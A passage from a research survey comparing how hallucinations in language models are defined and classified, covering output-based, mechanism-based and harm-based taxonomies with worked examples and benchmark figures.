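| Scheme | Ebola approval dated 2021 instead of 2019 | Chinese vaccine trials, which the article doesn't mention |
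|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
| Huang and colleagues | Context inconsistency, and also factual contradiction | Context inconsistency, to judge by their other examples |
| Zhang and colleagues | Conflict with input, and also with fact | Unclear, since nothing contradicts the input |
| Bang and colleagues | Intrinsic | Intrinsic |

All four schemes cover the wrong date, though two allow a second label. The sentence about China is harder to classify. Huang and colleagues have no explicit rule for true additions, but they count assuming an unstated gender as context inconsistency. Bang and colleagues count anything the input does not support as intrinsic, so they give the sentence the opposite label from Ji and colleagues. Bang, Ji and Pascale Fung worked on both papers, and the later paper presents its categories as aligned with those in the earlier one.

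The meaning of "extrinsic" has also shifted in other papers. Huang and colleagues, summarising the older split, describe extrinsic hallucinations as unverifiable from the source "or external knowledge bases", which Ji and colleagues did not require. *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a benchmark of Persian idioms and proverbs, describes them as information "unsupported by known facts", which would exclude the true sentence about China. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) takes its extrinsic test from HalluLens and tests intrinsic hallucination partly with questions whose answers are not in the accompanying passage. A model that answers one anyway usually adds something the passage neither supports nor contradicts, which fits Ji and colleagues' definition of extrinsic.

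### Whether training data can serve as a reference

Bang and colleagues defend the HalluLens definition by arguing that hallucination and factual error need different remedies. Teaching a model to decline when it is unsure prevents invented answers but doesn't give it the knowledge it lacks, as access to current documents does. If one score covers both problems, a developer can't tell which remedy worked.

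Few people outside a company can inspect the data its models were trained on. Bang and colleagues therefore write questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it, and also ask about invented things that no training data could contain. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes the Wikipedia assumption as a documented approximation. But checking an answer against Wikipedia is much the same as checking it for factual accuracy. The two checks give different results mainly when Wikipedia has changed since training or when the training data contained a mistake.

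False claims that models learn from their training data are common enough to matter. Huang and colleagues count the claim that Edison invented the light bulb as a hallucination, and attribute it to a misconception that appears often in training data. Bang and colleagues don't count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, so under their rule the same claim is not one, even though it gives the user a wrong answer.

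The definition works better when researchers control the training themselves. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) studies how privacy protection affects the facts a model learns from new data. It does not count a correct claim as a hallucination if the claim appears anywhere in the training data, even if the article under evaluation lacks it. But "the training data" can mean the original training data or the later fine-tuning data, and the paper separates the two. It counts a correct fact as a "finetuning hallucination" if the model learned it in its original training but the fine-tuning data lacks it.

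### How much researchers disagree

Two surveys have measured the confusion. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues read 103 papers on hallucination published up to April 2024, mostly from the main archive of language-processing research. Only 44 (42.7%) defined the term, while 87 tried to measure hallucination, so at least 43 tried to measure it without defining it.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found 31 different ways of framing hallucination across the papers. They broke definitions into eight attributes, such as fluency, confidence and contradiction of the source, and counted the combinations. This probably overstates the disagreement. Two definitions that differ only in whether they mention fluency count as separate frameworks, yet two annotators using them might well label the same sentences as hallucinations. Some differences do change the labels. Kim and colleagues found that 35% of recent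 papers define hallucination as confident incorrectness, which excludes hedged mistakes.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also surveyed 171 practitioners, about three quarters of them academics, and found 12 frameworks in their answers. Most answers referred to factual accuracy or faithfulness to the input. A little over half of the respondents preferred "hallucination" or offered no alternative. Among the others, "fabrication" was a popular substitute, and a few chose "confabulation" because it suggests a false memory without intent to deceive. About 12% connected hallucination with creativity, which is close to the term's old meaning in image processing.

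*Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò et al., 2025) looked only at studies in which people had judged hallucinations. Of the 64 such evaluations it found from 2019 to 2024, all but five defined the term, a much higher rate than in the earlier audit. The samples differ, but the rate may also be higher because researchers who ask people to mark hallucinations have to tell them what to look for.

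Definitions did not always specify what annotators should compare the text with. In 11 evaluations, Schmidtová and colleagues could not tell which reference the researchers had used. Seven others used external knowledge, and most of the rest used the source input. Nearly half of the evaluations concerned summaries, where the input is the natural choice, so these proportions are weak evidence of how researchers judge chatbots. The choice of reference varied most in question answering.

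Schmidtová and colleagues identify two other sources of variation. Researchers differ on whether an annotator needs a contradiction or only a lack of support to mark an error, and they were often vague about which they required. They also differ on how finely to divide the errors. 24 evaluations treated hallucination as a single phenomenon, while 20 used several categories.

Some definitions also combine what is wrong in the output with other bases for sorting. One evaluation of clinical text asked annotators to look for "missing or incorrect information" that could lead to errors in treatment after a patient leaves hospital. This definition covers both omissions and false statements, but only if they could cause harm. Another evaluation classed an error as major if a newspaper would have to print a correction for it. A translation study defined hallucinations and omissions separately, so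 an omitted warning that counts as a hallucination in the clinical study would not count as one there.

### A definition with the reference left open

Liu and colleagues propose to keep the word and make researchers fill in what it leaves unsaid. Their definition, first posted in December 2025 and revised in June 2026, has four main parts:

- The reference world, W, is whatever determines the truth for the task. It might be an article, a database, a chess position or the files on a computer.
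- The view function, V, specifies which part of that world the model can see.
- The conflict policy, P, states which source prevails when two of them disagree.
- The truth function, T, uses W and P to mark each claim as true, false or unknown.

Let x be the input, y the model's output, and C(y) the set of separate claims that the output makes. Then y hallucinates if and only if

T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y).

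Several of the earlier definitions amount to different choices of W. For a summary, W is the article. For a factual question, W is the real world, or in practice a source from a fixed date, such as a particular copy of Wikipedia. Under the HalluLens definition, W is the training data. The outdated answer about the Tokyo Olympics is therefore true in one reference world and false in another under the same rule.

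The conflict policy P matters when W contains more than one source. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the prompt contains a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. They suggest that a summarization researcher might call this a hallucination, while a researcher who studies factual questions might not. To work through the disagreement, we can keep both the passage and general knowledge in W and change only P.

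| Claim in the reply | The passage prevails | Real-world facts prevail |
|---|---|---|
| Holmes is a fictional character | Unknown, since the passage doesn't say | True |
| Holmes has no real address | False | True |
| Label for the reply | Hallucination | Not a hallucination |

If the model had answered "221B Baker Street", the labels would be reversed, because that answer agrees with the passage but no such person has ever lived there.

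The example also depends on how the annotator reads the claims. An annotator might take the passage as a statement about the stories and the reply as a statement about real life. There would then be no conflict for the policy to resolve. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that whoever designs the test must still choose how to divide a reply into claims, so their definition doesn't remove the old problem of the unit of annotation.

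The definition is also narrower than the word "unified" suggests. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model has a document describing Freedonia as a fictional country, and it replies that Freedonia has two million people. They label the population claim unknown, so that claim alone would not make the reply a hallucination. Ji and colleagues would call it extrinsic, because the document gives no population. Most extrinsic hallucinations in the original sense are claims whose truth the source leaves open, and these no longer count as hallucinations unless the designer adds a rule that anything absent from the source is false. That rule would restore the summarization definition. The designer would need to state it, because it determines how the sentence about China is classified.

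### What HalluWorld varied

Testing models under this definition requires worlds in which every relevant fact is available. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) uses three: simple game rooms on a grid, chess positions, and records of agents working at a computer's command line. A program checks each answer against the game state, the rules of chess, or an answer derived from the command-line record, so human annotators don't have to decide what counts as false.

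The questions fall into five types. Some are about what is visible now, some require the model to remember earlier observations, and some are about what will happen next. Others require it to combine evidence from several places, or cannot be answered from what it has seen. In the grid rooms, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with extended reasoning, incorrectly answered 0.4% of questions about what was visible and 25.3% of those about causes and consequences. Its overall error rate of 5.0% does not show this difference.

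Liu and colleagues also changed what the model saw while keeping the underlying world fixed. These are some of the resulting hallucination rates:

| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room drawn as a character grid instead of listed in words | GPT-5.5 | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| The same | GPT-4o-mini | 18.8% | 39.5% |
| Accurate notice board added to one grid level | Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.4% | 42.0% |
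| Incorrect description added to a chess position | GPT-5.5 | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| The same | GPT-4o | 62.9% | 57.8% |

The format alone doubled the rate for the weaker of the two models in the first comparison. A benchmark's single rate therefore depends partly on how its designers wrote out the problem. The result with the notice board is more surprising, because Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with it even though its information was correct. In chess, the extra line described the position with two pieces swapped. GPT-5.5 made more mistakes with this line, but GPT-4o made fewer, presumably because the description was still right about most of the chessboard.

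Models were worse at identifying questions that the evidence could not answer when the material was realistic. When the correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 0.1% of questions about the grid rooms and 23.1% of questions about command-line records, which ran to tens of thousands of characters. The two sets contain different questions, so length may not be the only reason for the gap.

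These experiments show that hallucination rates depend on V, the model's view, but provide much less evidence about P. The grid rooms include signs and notices that contradict what the model can observe, but the rule in the main experiments is always that the model's own observations prevail. Liu and colleagues varied whether a conflicting source was present, but not which source should prevail. The Holmes case depends on that choice, and they leave fuller tests of it to future work.

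HalluWorld also departs from the definition it applies. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers, so GPT-5.5, with 94.1% accuracy on command-line questions, had a hallucination rate of 5.9%. When the evidence cannot settle a question, a model that guesses correctly is still marked wrong, although its claim is true in the reference world. To treat that answer as false, the scorer has to read into it the additional claim that the evidence was sufficient.

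In one grid room, models had to predict which floor tiles would still be passable as a flood spread. Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes and OpenAI's o3 got 43.3% wrong. The benchmark classes o3's mistakes as hallucinations, though many of them would probably count as reasoning or calculation errors in Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' taxonomy. A developer comparing the two sets of results might conclude that o3 invents facts, when it may only have miscounted how far the water would travel.

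### What an explicit choice can settle

Stating W, V and P does not tell anyone which values to choose. Suppose the patient's leaflet from the earlier example says 5 mg, but current guidelines now recommend 2.5 mg. A model that answers 2.5 mg has hallucinated if the leaflet takes precedence, but is correct if the guidelines do. A researcher testing whether models follow documents has reason to choose the leaflet, while a hospital has reason to choose the guidelines. Liu and colleagues accept that such policies may be subjective, but argue that evaluations already contain one and that readers should be able to see it.

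If two benchmarks publish their scoring policies, a reader can tell whether their results differ because of the model's behavior or because of the rules. If they also publish the replies and the claims extracted from them, someone else can score the same replies under the other policy, even without agreement on what hallucination means.

It does require researchers to report their choices, which they often fail to do. Schmidtová and colleagues identified 47 evaluations from venues with a checklist that asks authors for the full instructions given to annotators, and 14 of them (30%) provided no guidelines. Researchers might also ignore a request to state W, V and P unless reviewers enforce it.

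Even a fully specified definition of hallucination covers only part of what can go wrong in an output. A summary of the leaflet that leaves out a warning about alcohol may contain no false claim, and so no hallucination under Liu and colleagues' rule, but it may be no safer for the patient than a summary with a false claim. A model that refuses every question would also get a perfect score, because it makes no claims about the subject. Bang and colleagues guard against this by measuring refusals alongside hallucinations, and in their test of short factual questions the ideal model answers every question. The model that named Paris when the user wanted a translation would also pass under Liu and colleagues' rule, as would an agent that understood its situation correctly but chose a bad plan.

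Liu and colleagues intend some of these exclusions. They regard hallucination as one kind of error among several, and don't want the word to come to mean any failure by an agent. This is sensible, but their proposal defines one category rather than a taxonomy. Anyone who adopts it still needs categories for omissions, unwarranted refusals, ignored instructions and faulty reasoning, and rules for outputs that fit more than one.

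Despite the dispute over hallucination, output-based sorting still allows a fair comparison between unlike systems, the advantage that van Miltenburg and colleagues saw in it. Where a program can determine the truth, as in chess, the labelling also takes little enough work to repeat for each new model.

Liu and colleagues call hallucination "inaccurate (internal) world modeling" and distinguish it from incentive errors, in which a model may register its own uncertainty but answers confidently because training rewarded confident answers. Their truth function cannot separate the two because it marks a false claim the same way in both cases. The two errors might need different fixes, such as better information for hallucination and a change in what training rewards for incentive errors.

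## Sorting by mechanism

The main reason to sort errors by cause is that two false answers can look the same and still need different repairs. If a model never learned who won a minor election, a developer can connect it to a search engine or train it further. If it learned the winner's name but gives the wrong one when the question is worded a certain way, changing the prompt may be enough. An output-based scheme would put both answers under factual errors.

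*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on this idea by linking patterns of failure to probable causes so that engineers can choose a remedy. Li and colleagues' responsibility labels for agent failures serve a similar purpose. Helping engineers choose a remedy is also a demanding test for mechanism-based schemes. If errors in two categories respond equally well to the same fixes, separating them doesn't help with repairs, however plausible the causes sound.

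### What researchers check before choosing a fix

Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these papers, 40% count any factual error as a hallucination, 35% count only confident errors, 21% count departures from a source, and 4% count contradictions within a response.

The audit also recorded whether each paper concluded that the model needed new knowledge, and whether anyone had checked if the model's errors persisted when the question was reworded. According to the published list, 48 papers concluded that new knowledge was at least partly necessary, and 41 of those had not tried rewording. The 41 include papers to which the check didn't apply, and several are benchmarks that weren't meant to fix anything. But a team that adds a search engine without first rewording the question cannot tell whether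 the model lacked the fact.

Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers before showing them any taxonomy. When asked which dimensions matter most, 19 chose whether the model lacks the relevant knowledge or misapplies it, and 18 chose whether the error comes from the training data or arises while the model is answering. Only a handful chose the type of task. Twenty-three said that hallucination should be kept separate from uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. The sample is small and includes only specialists, so the survey is evidence of what they want from a taxonomy but offers little evidence of whether such a taxonomy works.

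### Asking the same question thirty ways

The rewording test that Kim and colleagues propose needs no access to the model's internals. If the model answers a question wrongly, they ask it again under different combinations of wording, instructions and decoding settings (which control how much randomness enters the choice of each word). None of these changes may add a hint.

Let r(c) be the model's response under condition c, where c ranges over the original prompt and all the test conditions. If the answer to the original prompt was wrong, the question receives exactly one label:

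| Label | Formal condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | correct(r(c)) = 1 for some c | At least one version gets the right answer |
| Expressed uncertainty | correct(r(c)) = 0 for every c, and uncertain(r(c)) = 1 for some c | No version gets the right answer, but the model admits doubt at least once |
| Confabulation | correct(r(c)) = 0 and uncertain(r(c)) = 0 for every c | The model is wrong every time and never admits doubt |

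Only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people often answer "two", even though they know it was Noah's ark. Confabulation is a clinical term for false accounts that fill gaps in memory.

The questions came from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, two collections of short factual questions, and the models had to answer from memory. Each question had 30 rewordings, but about ten were enough for stable labels, which agreed with the labels based on all 30 at a kappa of about 0.8. This kappa compares two sets of labels from the same procedure, so it is not evidence that separate annotators would agree. The ten were also drawn from the 30, so some agreement is built in. The result is still useful to a team deciding how many rewordings to use.

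A single correct response is enough to classify a question as a semantic illusion. One model answered the median semantic illusion correctly on 17% of rewordings, and the other on 13%. Kim and colleagues ruled out hints by checking that the rewordings did not make the correct answer more likely, but some of the correct responses could still be lucky guesses.

Likewise, one admission of doubt turns a confabulation into expressed uncertainty. When every instruction only asked for an answer, 36% of the wrongly answered questions were confabulations, 62% were semantic illusions and 2% were expressed uncertainty. The team then added another instruction ending "If uncertain, say: I don't know." Confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, while the share of semantic illusions barely changed.

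Allowing the model to admit ignorance removed about nine in ten confabulations from the count. But each label applies to a question across all the conditions under which the model answered it. A user who asks the original question without giving that permission may still get the same confident falsehood.

### Whether the labels predicted the fixes

Kim and colleagues then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The methods received only the original questions, without the rewordings or the labels. Seven of them rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty, and these are their average results:

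| Result | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected errors corrected, answer-only instructions | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Detected errors corrected, "I don't know" allowed | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |
| Errors missed, answer-only instructions | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Errors missed, "I don't know" allowed | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |

A useful pair of categories should differ in correction rate, as these do, at about 30% and 4%. A developer who knows that an error is a confabulation has good reason not to spend time on these methods.

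The labels were less useful for predicting what would work instead. If confabulations come from missing knowledge, methods that supply outside knowledge should be especially good at correcting them. Those methods corrected about 20% of confabulations, far more than the other methods did, but they corrected semantic illusions at an even higher rate. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added material may not have contained the missing fact. If they are right, a developer can infer from the label that rewording will fail, but not whether a particular document will help.

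Kim and colleagues address the objection that the main result is circular because a confabulation is by definition an error that rewording doesn't fix. They reply that the correction methods didn't use the rewordings, and that the gap also appears for methods that change decoding or the model's internal states. This answers most of the objection, but a semantic illusion is a question the model sometimes gets right, so any method that makes it answer again has some chance of success. Part of the 30% may come from giving the model another try.

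The categories also helped to show what hallucination detectors respond to. On average, the seven uncertainty-based methods gave their highest hallucination scores to expressed uncertainty, which isn't hallucination under these definitions. A detector could therefore appear effective by flagging answers such as "I'm not sure". Methods that use the model's internal states detected confabulations better than methods that look for doubt in its wording, as expected, since confabulations are worded without doubt. Individual methods varied widely, though, and the 50.4% miss rate for confabulations has a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points.

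### Looking for the cause in the training data

A model's training data offers another kind of evidence. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models and traced samples of the false statements back to large collections of training text. In its scheme, an error is Type A if the correct fact was in the text, and Type B if the text contained the false claim or a statement the model took out of context. If the text had neither, the error is Type C, a fabrication.

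The likely cause varied with the task. Models that write Python code sometimes import packages that don't exist. Depending on the model, between 38% and 72% of these names appeared in the training text. Some were names of files in someone's own project, and others were packages that had since been withdrawn. When models named the wrong college for a US senator, the training text often contained the correct one. When they described meetings between historical figures who were never alive at the same time, the two names rarely appeared in the same document, so the text gave little basis for the claim.

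One error can belong to two types. If a training collection contains news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy sites that say he was born in Kenya, a model that answers "Kenya" has made both a Type A and a Type B error. The classification rules also changed between tasks. For senators, Type A required a Wikipedia article that gave the right college. For the impossible meetings, it required both people's birth and death dates to appear in documents that named them, since a model could work out from those dates that the two never met. Type A counts from the two tasks therefore measure different things.

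It is also hard to show that the text caused the error. In the package study, only OLMo had publicly disclosed training data, so Ravichander and colleagues searched public collections as stand-ins for the Llama and GPT models' data. Even a match in the real training data would not prove that the model learned the name there. Someone would have to retrain the model without those documents and see whether the error disappeared. Ravichander and colleagues leave such causal tests to future work.

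They suggest that retrieving documents could help with rare facts, and that models should express uncertainty when the documents don't have the answer. They did not test whether the three types of error respond differently to these fixes. A developer may not need to know the type to catch an invented package, because looking up each name in the official Python index, as the benchmark does, catches the error whatever its cause. Diagnosing the cause is mainly useful when no such check is available.

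### What the model knows and how certain it is

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) sort errors by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and how certain it is of its answer. They asked the model each question six times in the same wording. They counted it as having the knowledge if all six answers were correct and as lacking the knowledge if none were. They set aside the 3% to 5% of questions with a mix of right and wrong answers.

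The models got between 4% and 14% of the known questions wrong when asked again with different prompts, some as mild as an instruction to be accurate. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful responses.

To measure certainty, they used signals such as the probability the model assigned to the start of its answer. This gives four categories:

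| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Has the knowledge | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Lacks the knowledge | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Confident errors made up 9% to 43% of the errors that models made despite having the knowledge. Detection methods that rely on uncertainty tend to miss them. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), an earlier paper in the same line of research, used a different name for these errors, CHOKE, short for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence".

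Simhi and colleagues tested the knowledge distinction with a method called steering. They averaged a model's internal states over correct answers and over false ones, and then added the difference to its state as it answered:

new state = old state + α × (average for correct answers − average for false answers)

Steering supplies no facts, so it should help only when the model already has the answer. It corrected 13% to 21% of errors made when the model had the answer, compared with 5% to 7% of errors made when the model appeared to lack it.

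This is better evidence than a second round of questions, because the test uses a different method from the one that assigned the labels. But most errors in both groups remained. If steering cannot add facts, the 5% to 7% must include some questions whose answers the model already stored or produced by chance.

The errors also differed greatly between models. On questions that two models both knew the answers to, the overlap between their errors was only 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 means they missed exactly the same questions. A benchmark therefore can't come with fixed labels for the causes of errors, as it can with correct answers, and someone has to diagnose each new model separately.

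### Features that mark a familiar name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for causes inside the model. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They collected the names of basketball players, films, songs and cities, and counted a name as known if Google's Gemma 2 could give at least two correct facts about it and unknown if the model got every fact wrong. Some features were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones.

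They then changed the features to see how the model's answers would change. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smallest Gemma 2 model refuse almost every question in a set of 100 about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. In one example, strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger models they tested.

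Ferrando and colleagues also traced part of how this happens. Parts of the model normally pick out facts attached to a name and carry them to the answer. The "unknown" feature reduced these parts' attention to the name.

Of these studies, this one offers the most direct evidence of a mechanism, because the researchers altered the supposed cause and the behaviour changed. The mechanism helps explain why a model attempts an answer instead of declining, but not why the answer is wrong. For example, a model may recognise a senator's name and still get the senator's college wrong.

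A separate feature, measured just before the model answered, distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At 0.73, the feature is informative but would misjudge many answers.

### Position in embedding space

Geometric taxonomies sort errors by their position in an embedding space, where each text is a point and similar texts are close together. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) distinguishes three types. An unfaithful answer lies closer to the question than to the document the user supplied. A confabulation lies outside the region where plausible answers to the question fall. A factual error lies inside that region, because it has the same form and vocabulary as a correct answer.

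When the question is what the capital of Australia is, the wrong answer "Sydney" is geometrically close to the correct answer "Canberra". Marín predicts that this geometry cannot separate such errors from correct answers. On a set of common misconceptions, the proposed measure scored an AUROC of 0.54, close to chance.

An earlier version from January 2026, *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs*, had reported that detection of the other types did not transfer between subject areas. On standard benchmarks with model-written falsehoods, a detector tuned on one subject area had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.99 in that area but 0.50, no better than chance, in others.

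The revised paper suggests that benchmarks are part of the problem. Detection rates were 88% to 97% on a benchmark of falsehoods that a model wrote on request, but 69% to 78% on 212 false answers that one non-expert wrote from memory. Marín argues that text written on request contains traces of the instruction, which detectors may pick up instead of the error. One person's answers are limited evidence of how detectors perform in real use, but the drop is a good reason to distrust the higher figures.

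This scheme makes useful predictions about detection, but it doesn't really sort errors by mechanism. A separate program calculates the positions from the finished text, so they aren't evidence of what happened inside the model that wrote it. The word "confabulation" also means something different here. A model that confidently answered "Sydney" under every rewording would be confabulating according to Kim and colleagues, but making a factual error according to Marín.

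*Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) proposes three other types, based on how words cluster in a model's own embedding space: drift toward the centre when the context is weak, convergence on the wrong cluster, and errors where there is no cluster. A follow-up, *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (2026), used prompts designed to trigger each type in GPT-2, a small, old model. The first two types separated in at most three of 20 runs. Measurable differences between regions of the space evidently don't guarantee that errors can be sorted by region.

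### One wrong answer under four diagnoses

Suppose a model is asked six times, in the same words, where a senator went to college, and is wrong every time. Three of 30 rewordings produce the right answer. The model knows several other facts about the senator, and its training data includes an article that names the college. The four schemes that use evidence about the model or its training would describe this invented case as follows:

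| Scheme | Label | What the label suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Semantic illusion | Try a different prompt or decoding setting |
| Simhi and colleagues | Lacks the knowledge | Supply the fact, since steering will seldom help |
| Ravichander and colleagues | Type A | The model could have learned the fact |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Known name | The model will probably answer instead of declining |

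The last two labels are compatible with either of the first two. But the first two contradict each other, although both are supposed to show whether the model has the knowledge, because Simhi and colleagues test for knowledge with a single wording and Kim and colleagues use many. Some of the errors that Simhi and colleagues attribute to missing knowledge would probably count as semantic illusions under Kim and colleagues' test, which might also explain why steering corrected a few of them.

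A label based on mechanism always depends on which tests researchers ran. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) acknowledges that it used only four settings to provoke errors and one way to measure knowledge. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts a model never stored from facts it stored but can't recall, and adds a category for facts the model can recall only when it reasons before answering. It also acknowledges that its tests may miss facts a model has stored.

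Kim and colleagues accept this dependence and call their labels diagnostics rather than intrinsic properties of a model. Adding test conditions can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so they treat the share of confabulations as an upper limit on inaccessible knowledge. They recommend publishing a curve that shows how the labels change as rewordings are added, so that readers can judge whether a team stopped too early. Teams comparing their counts would also need to use the same instructions, since a single sentence permitting "I don't know" changed the results so much.

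### When causes overlap or stay hidden

Errors often have more than one cause. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) sorts causes by whether they arise in the data, in training or when the model produces an answer, but lets the categories overlap because a problem at one stage can spread to the next. In the leaflet example, the model may have given the wrong dose because it missed the passage or because a learned dose overrode it. In either case, some rewording of the patient's question might produce the correct 5 mg, so the rewording test could give both causes the same label. But moving the passage within the prompt might help only if the model had missed it. Kim and colleagues tested questions without documents, so their results don't show how well the labels would work when the model is given a leaflet.

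One cause can also produce different symptoms. A model that lacks a fact may give a made-up answer or the reply "I don't know," depending on its instructions. An output-based scheme would separate these responses, even though the same missing fact caused both.

Causes can overlap, so it is unwise to insist on one per error. The overlap is less of a problem if each label records which change corrected the answer. A developer could note that moving the passage worked and rewording the question didn't, without claiming to have found the only cause. This takes more runs than assigning a single label, but it gives the developer the information they need.

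Outsiders usually cannot inspect the internal states or training data of commercial models. That rules out the methods of Ferrando and colleagues, and it forced Ravichander and colleagues to search substitute collections. Rewording still works because it requires only the model's answers. Researchers can also control what information the model is given. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) includes questions about a value that is missing from a supplied document, and evaluates whether the response was appropriate given what was available. If a model supplies the value anyway, researchers can tell that it made the value up without looking inside the model.

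These findings may not fully carry over to the largest commercial models. The experiments with correction methods, steering and internal features all used models with at most 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Larger models may know more of the answers and express uncertainty differently, so the proportions and correction rates could differ.

Behavioural tests are also only a proxy for what happens inside a model, as Kim and colleagues say about their own tests. A correct answer to a reworded question doesn't show where the model stored the fact or why the original wording failed. Access to the internals doesn't entirely remove this problem. Ferrando and colleagues found their features by first sorting names by the model's answers, and they acknowledge that a model may guess correctly about a name it doesn't know.

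How much the proxy matters depends on the purpose. Explaining hallucination requires evidence that a particular process produced the answer, which rewording alone can't provide. But a label that predicts whether a new prompt will help is useful to someone who has to repair a system quickly, even if nobody yet knows why.

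## Sorting by harm

Hospitals and regulators often need to know who a mistake could hurt before they know what caused it. Harm-based schemes, most of which come from safety and policy work, serve that need. They also cover behaviour that other schemes would not treat as an error. For example, a model's instructions for making a bomb could get people killed even if they are accurate and are what the user asked for.

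### Hazard, harm and severity

A hazard is a potential source of harm, while harm is the damage itself. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from the OECD. In the leaflet example, the reply that doubles the patient's dose is a hazard as soon as the model writes it. It causes harm only if the patient takes the extra medicine and is hurt by it.

The OECD's reporting scheme uses "hazard" for an event rather than a piece of text. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, property damage or a violation of rights. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. A published count of hazards may therefore refer to bad replies in a test or to events in the world.

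*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, draws finer distinctions among cases in which nobody was hurt. In a harm event, harm definitely occurred; in a harm issue, it did not but reasonably could have. A near-miss is a harm issue in which harm was imminent, as when a pharmacist phones just as the patient is about to swallow the double dose. A chatbot that is likely to give the same wrong dose to future patients is a harm issue, but not yet a near-miss.

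The severity of a harm is separate from its type. A bruise and a death are both physical harm, so a scheme that records only the type will count them together.

### From lists of risks to records of damage

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) summarises two older taxonomies that still shape the field. In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published six risk areas: representation and toxicity, misinformation, malicious use, information and safety, threats to people's autonomy and integrity, and damage to society, the economy or the environment. In 2023, Shelby and colleagues described five kinds of sociotechnical harm, meaning harm that arises from a technology together with the society that uses it. Their categories are representational harms, allocative harms (such as unfairly denying someone a job), poor quality of service for some groups, harms between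 people, and harms to social systems.

Most of Shelby and colleagues' categories describe types of damage. The DeepMind list is more mixed. "Misinformation" describes the content and "malicious use" describes the user's intent, so a scammer's fake news report could go under either.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues published in 2024, collects 967 risks from 43 earlier frameworks. It adds a seventh area, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", to DeepMind's six. That category is useful in such a collection, but it describes a defect in the system without specifying the damage the defect does.

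Rao and colleagues show how much one extra category can matter. They collected 2,863 distinct risks from model cards, which developers publish to describe their models, and had a language model sort them under both the MIT and DeepMind schemes. Under the MIT scheme, 44% fell under discrimination and toxicity and 37% under system safety and failures. The DeepMind scheme has no category for ordinary bugs and weak performance, so risks that fitted nowhere else went into representation and toxicity, which rose to over 62%. Someone who saw only the 62% figure would conclude that developers write mostly about bias, but a good part of that total is technical faults.

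Both schemes sort risks that people foresee. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* instead sorts incidents reported in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Ten of its 13 categories are based on CSET's taxonomy, and the three additions are psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. A language model rates each incident in every category on five levels from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic", so the same incident can be severe financially and negligible physically. Hoffmann and Frase had left severity to later versions of their framework.

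The most detailed of these schemes is HARM66+, which Khan and Prithula (2026) present in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*. It has 66 types of harm in eleven categories, six for harm to individual people and five for harm to everything else, such as ecosystems, infrastructure and companies. Khan and Prithula record the victim, duration and reversibility of the harm separately from its type.

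| Scheme | What it sorts | Categories | What it records besides type |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Risks described in earlier frameworks | 7 | Whether a human or an AI causes the risk, whether on purpose, and when |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Reported incidents | 13 | Severity, on five levels |
| HARM66+ | Harms from any source | 66 types in 11 categories | Victim, reversibility and duration |
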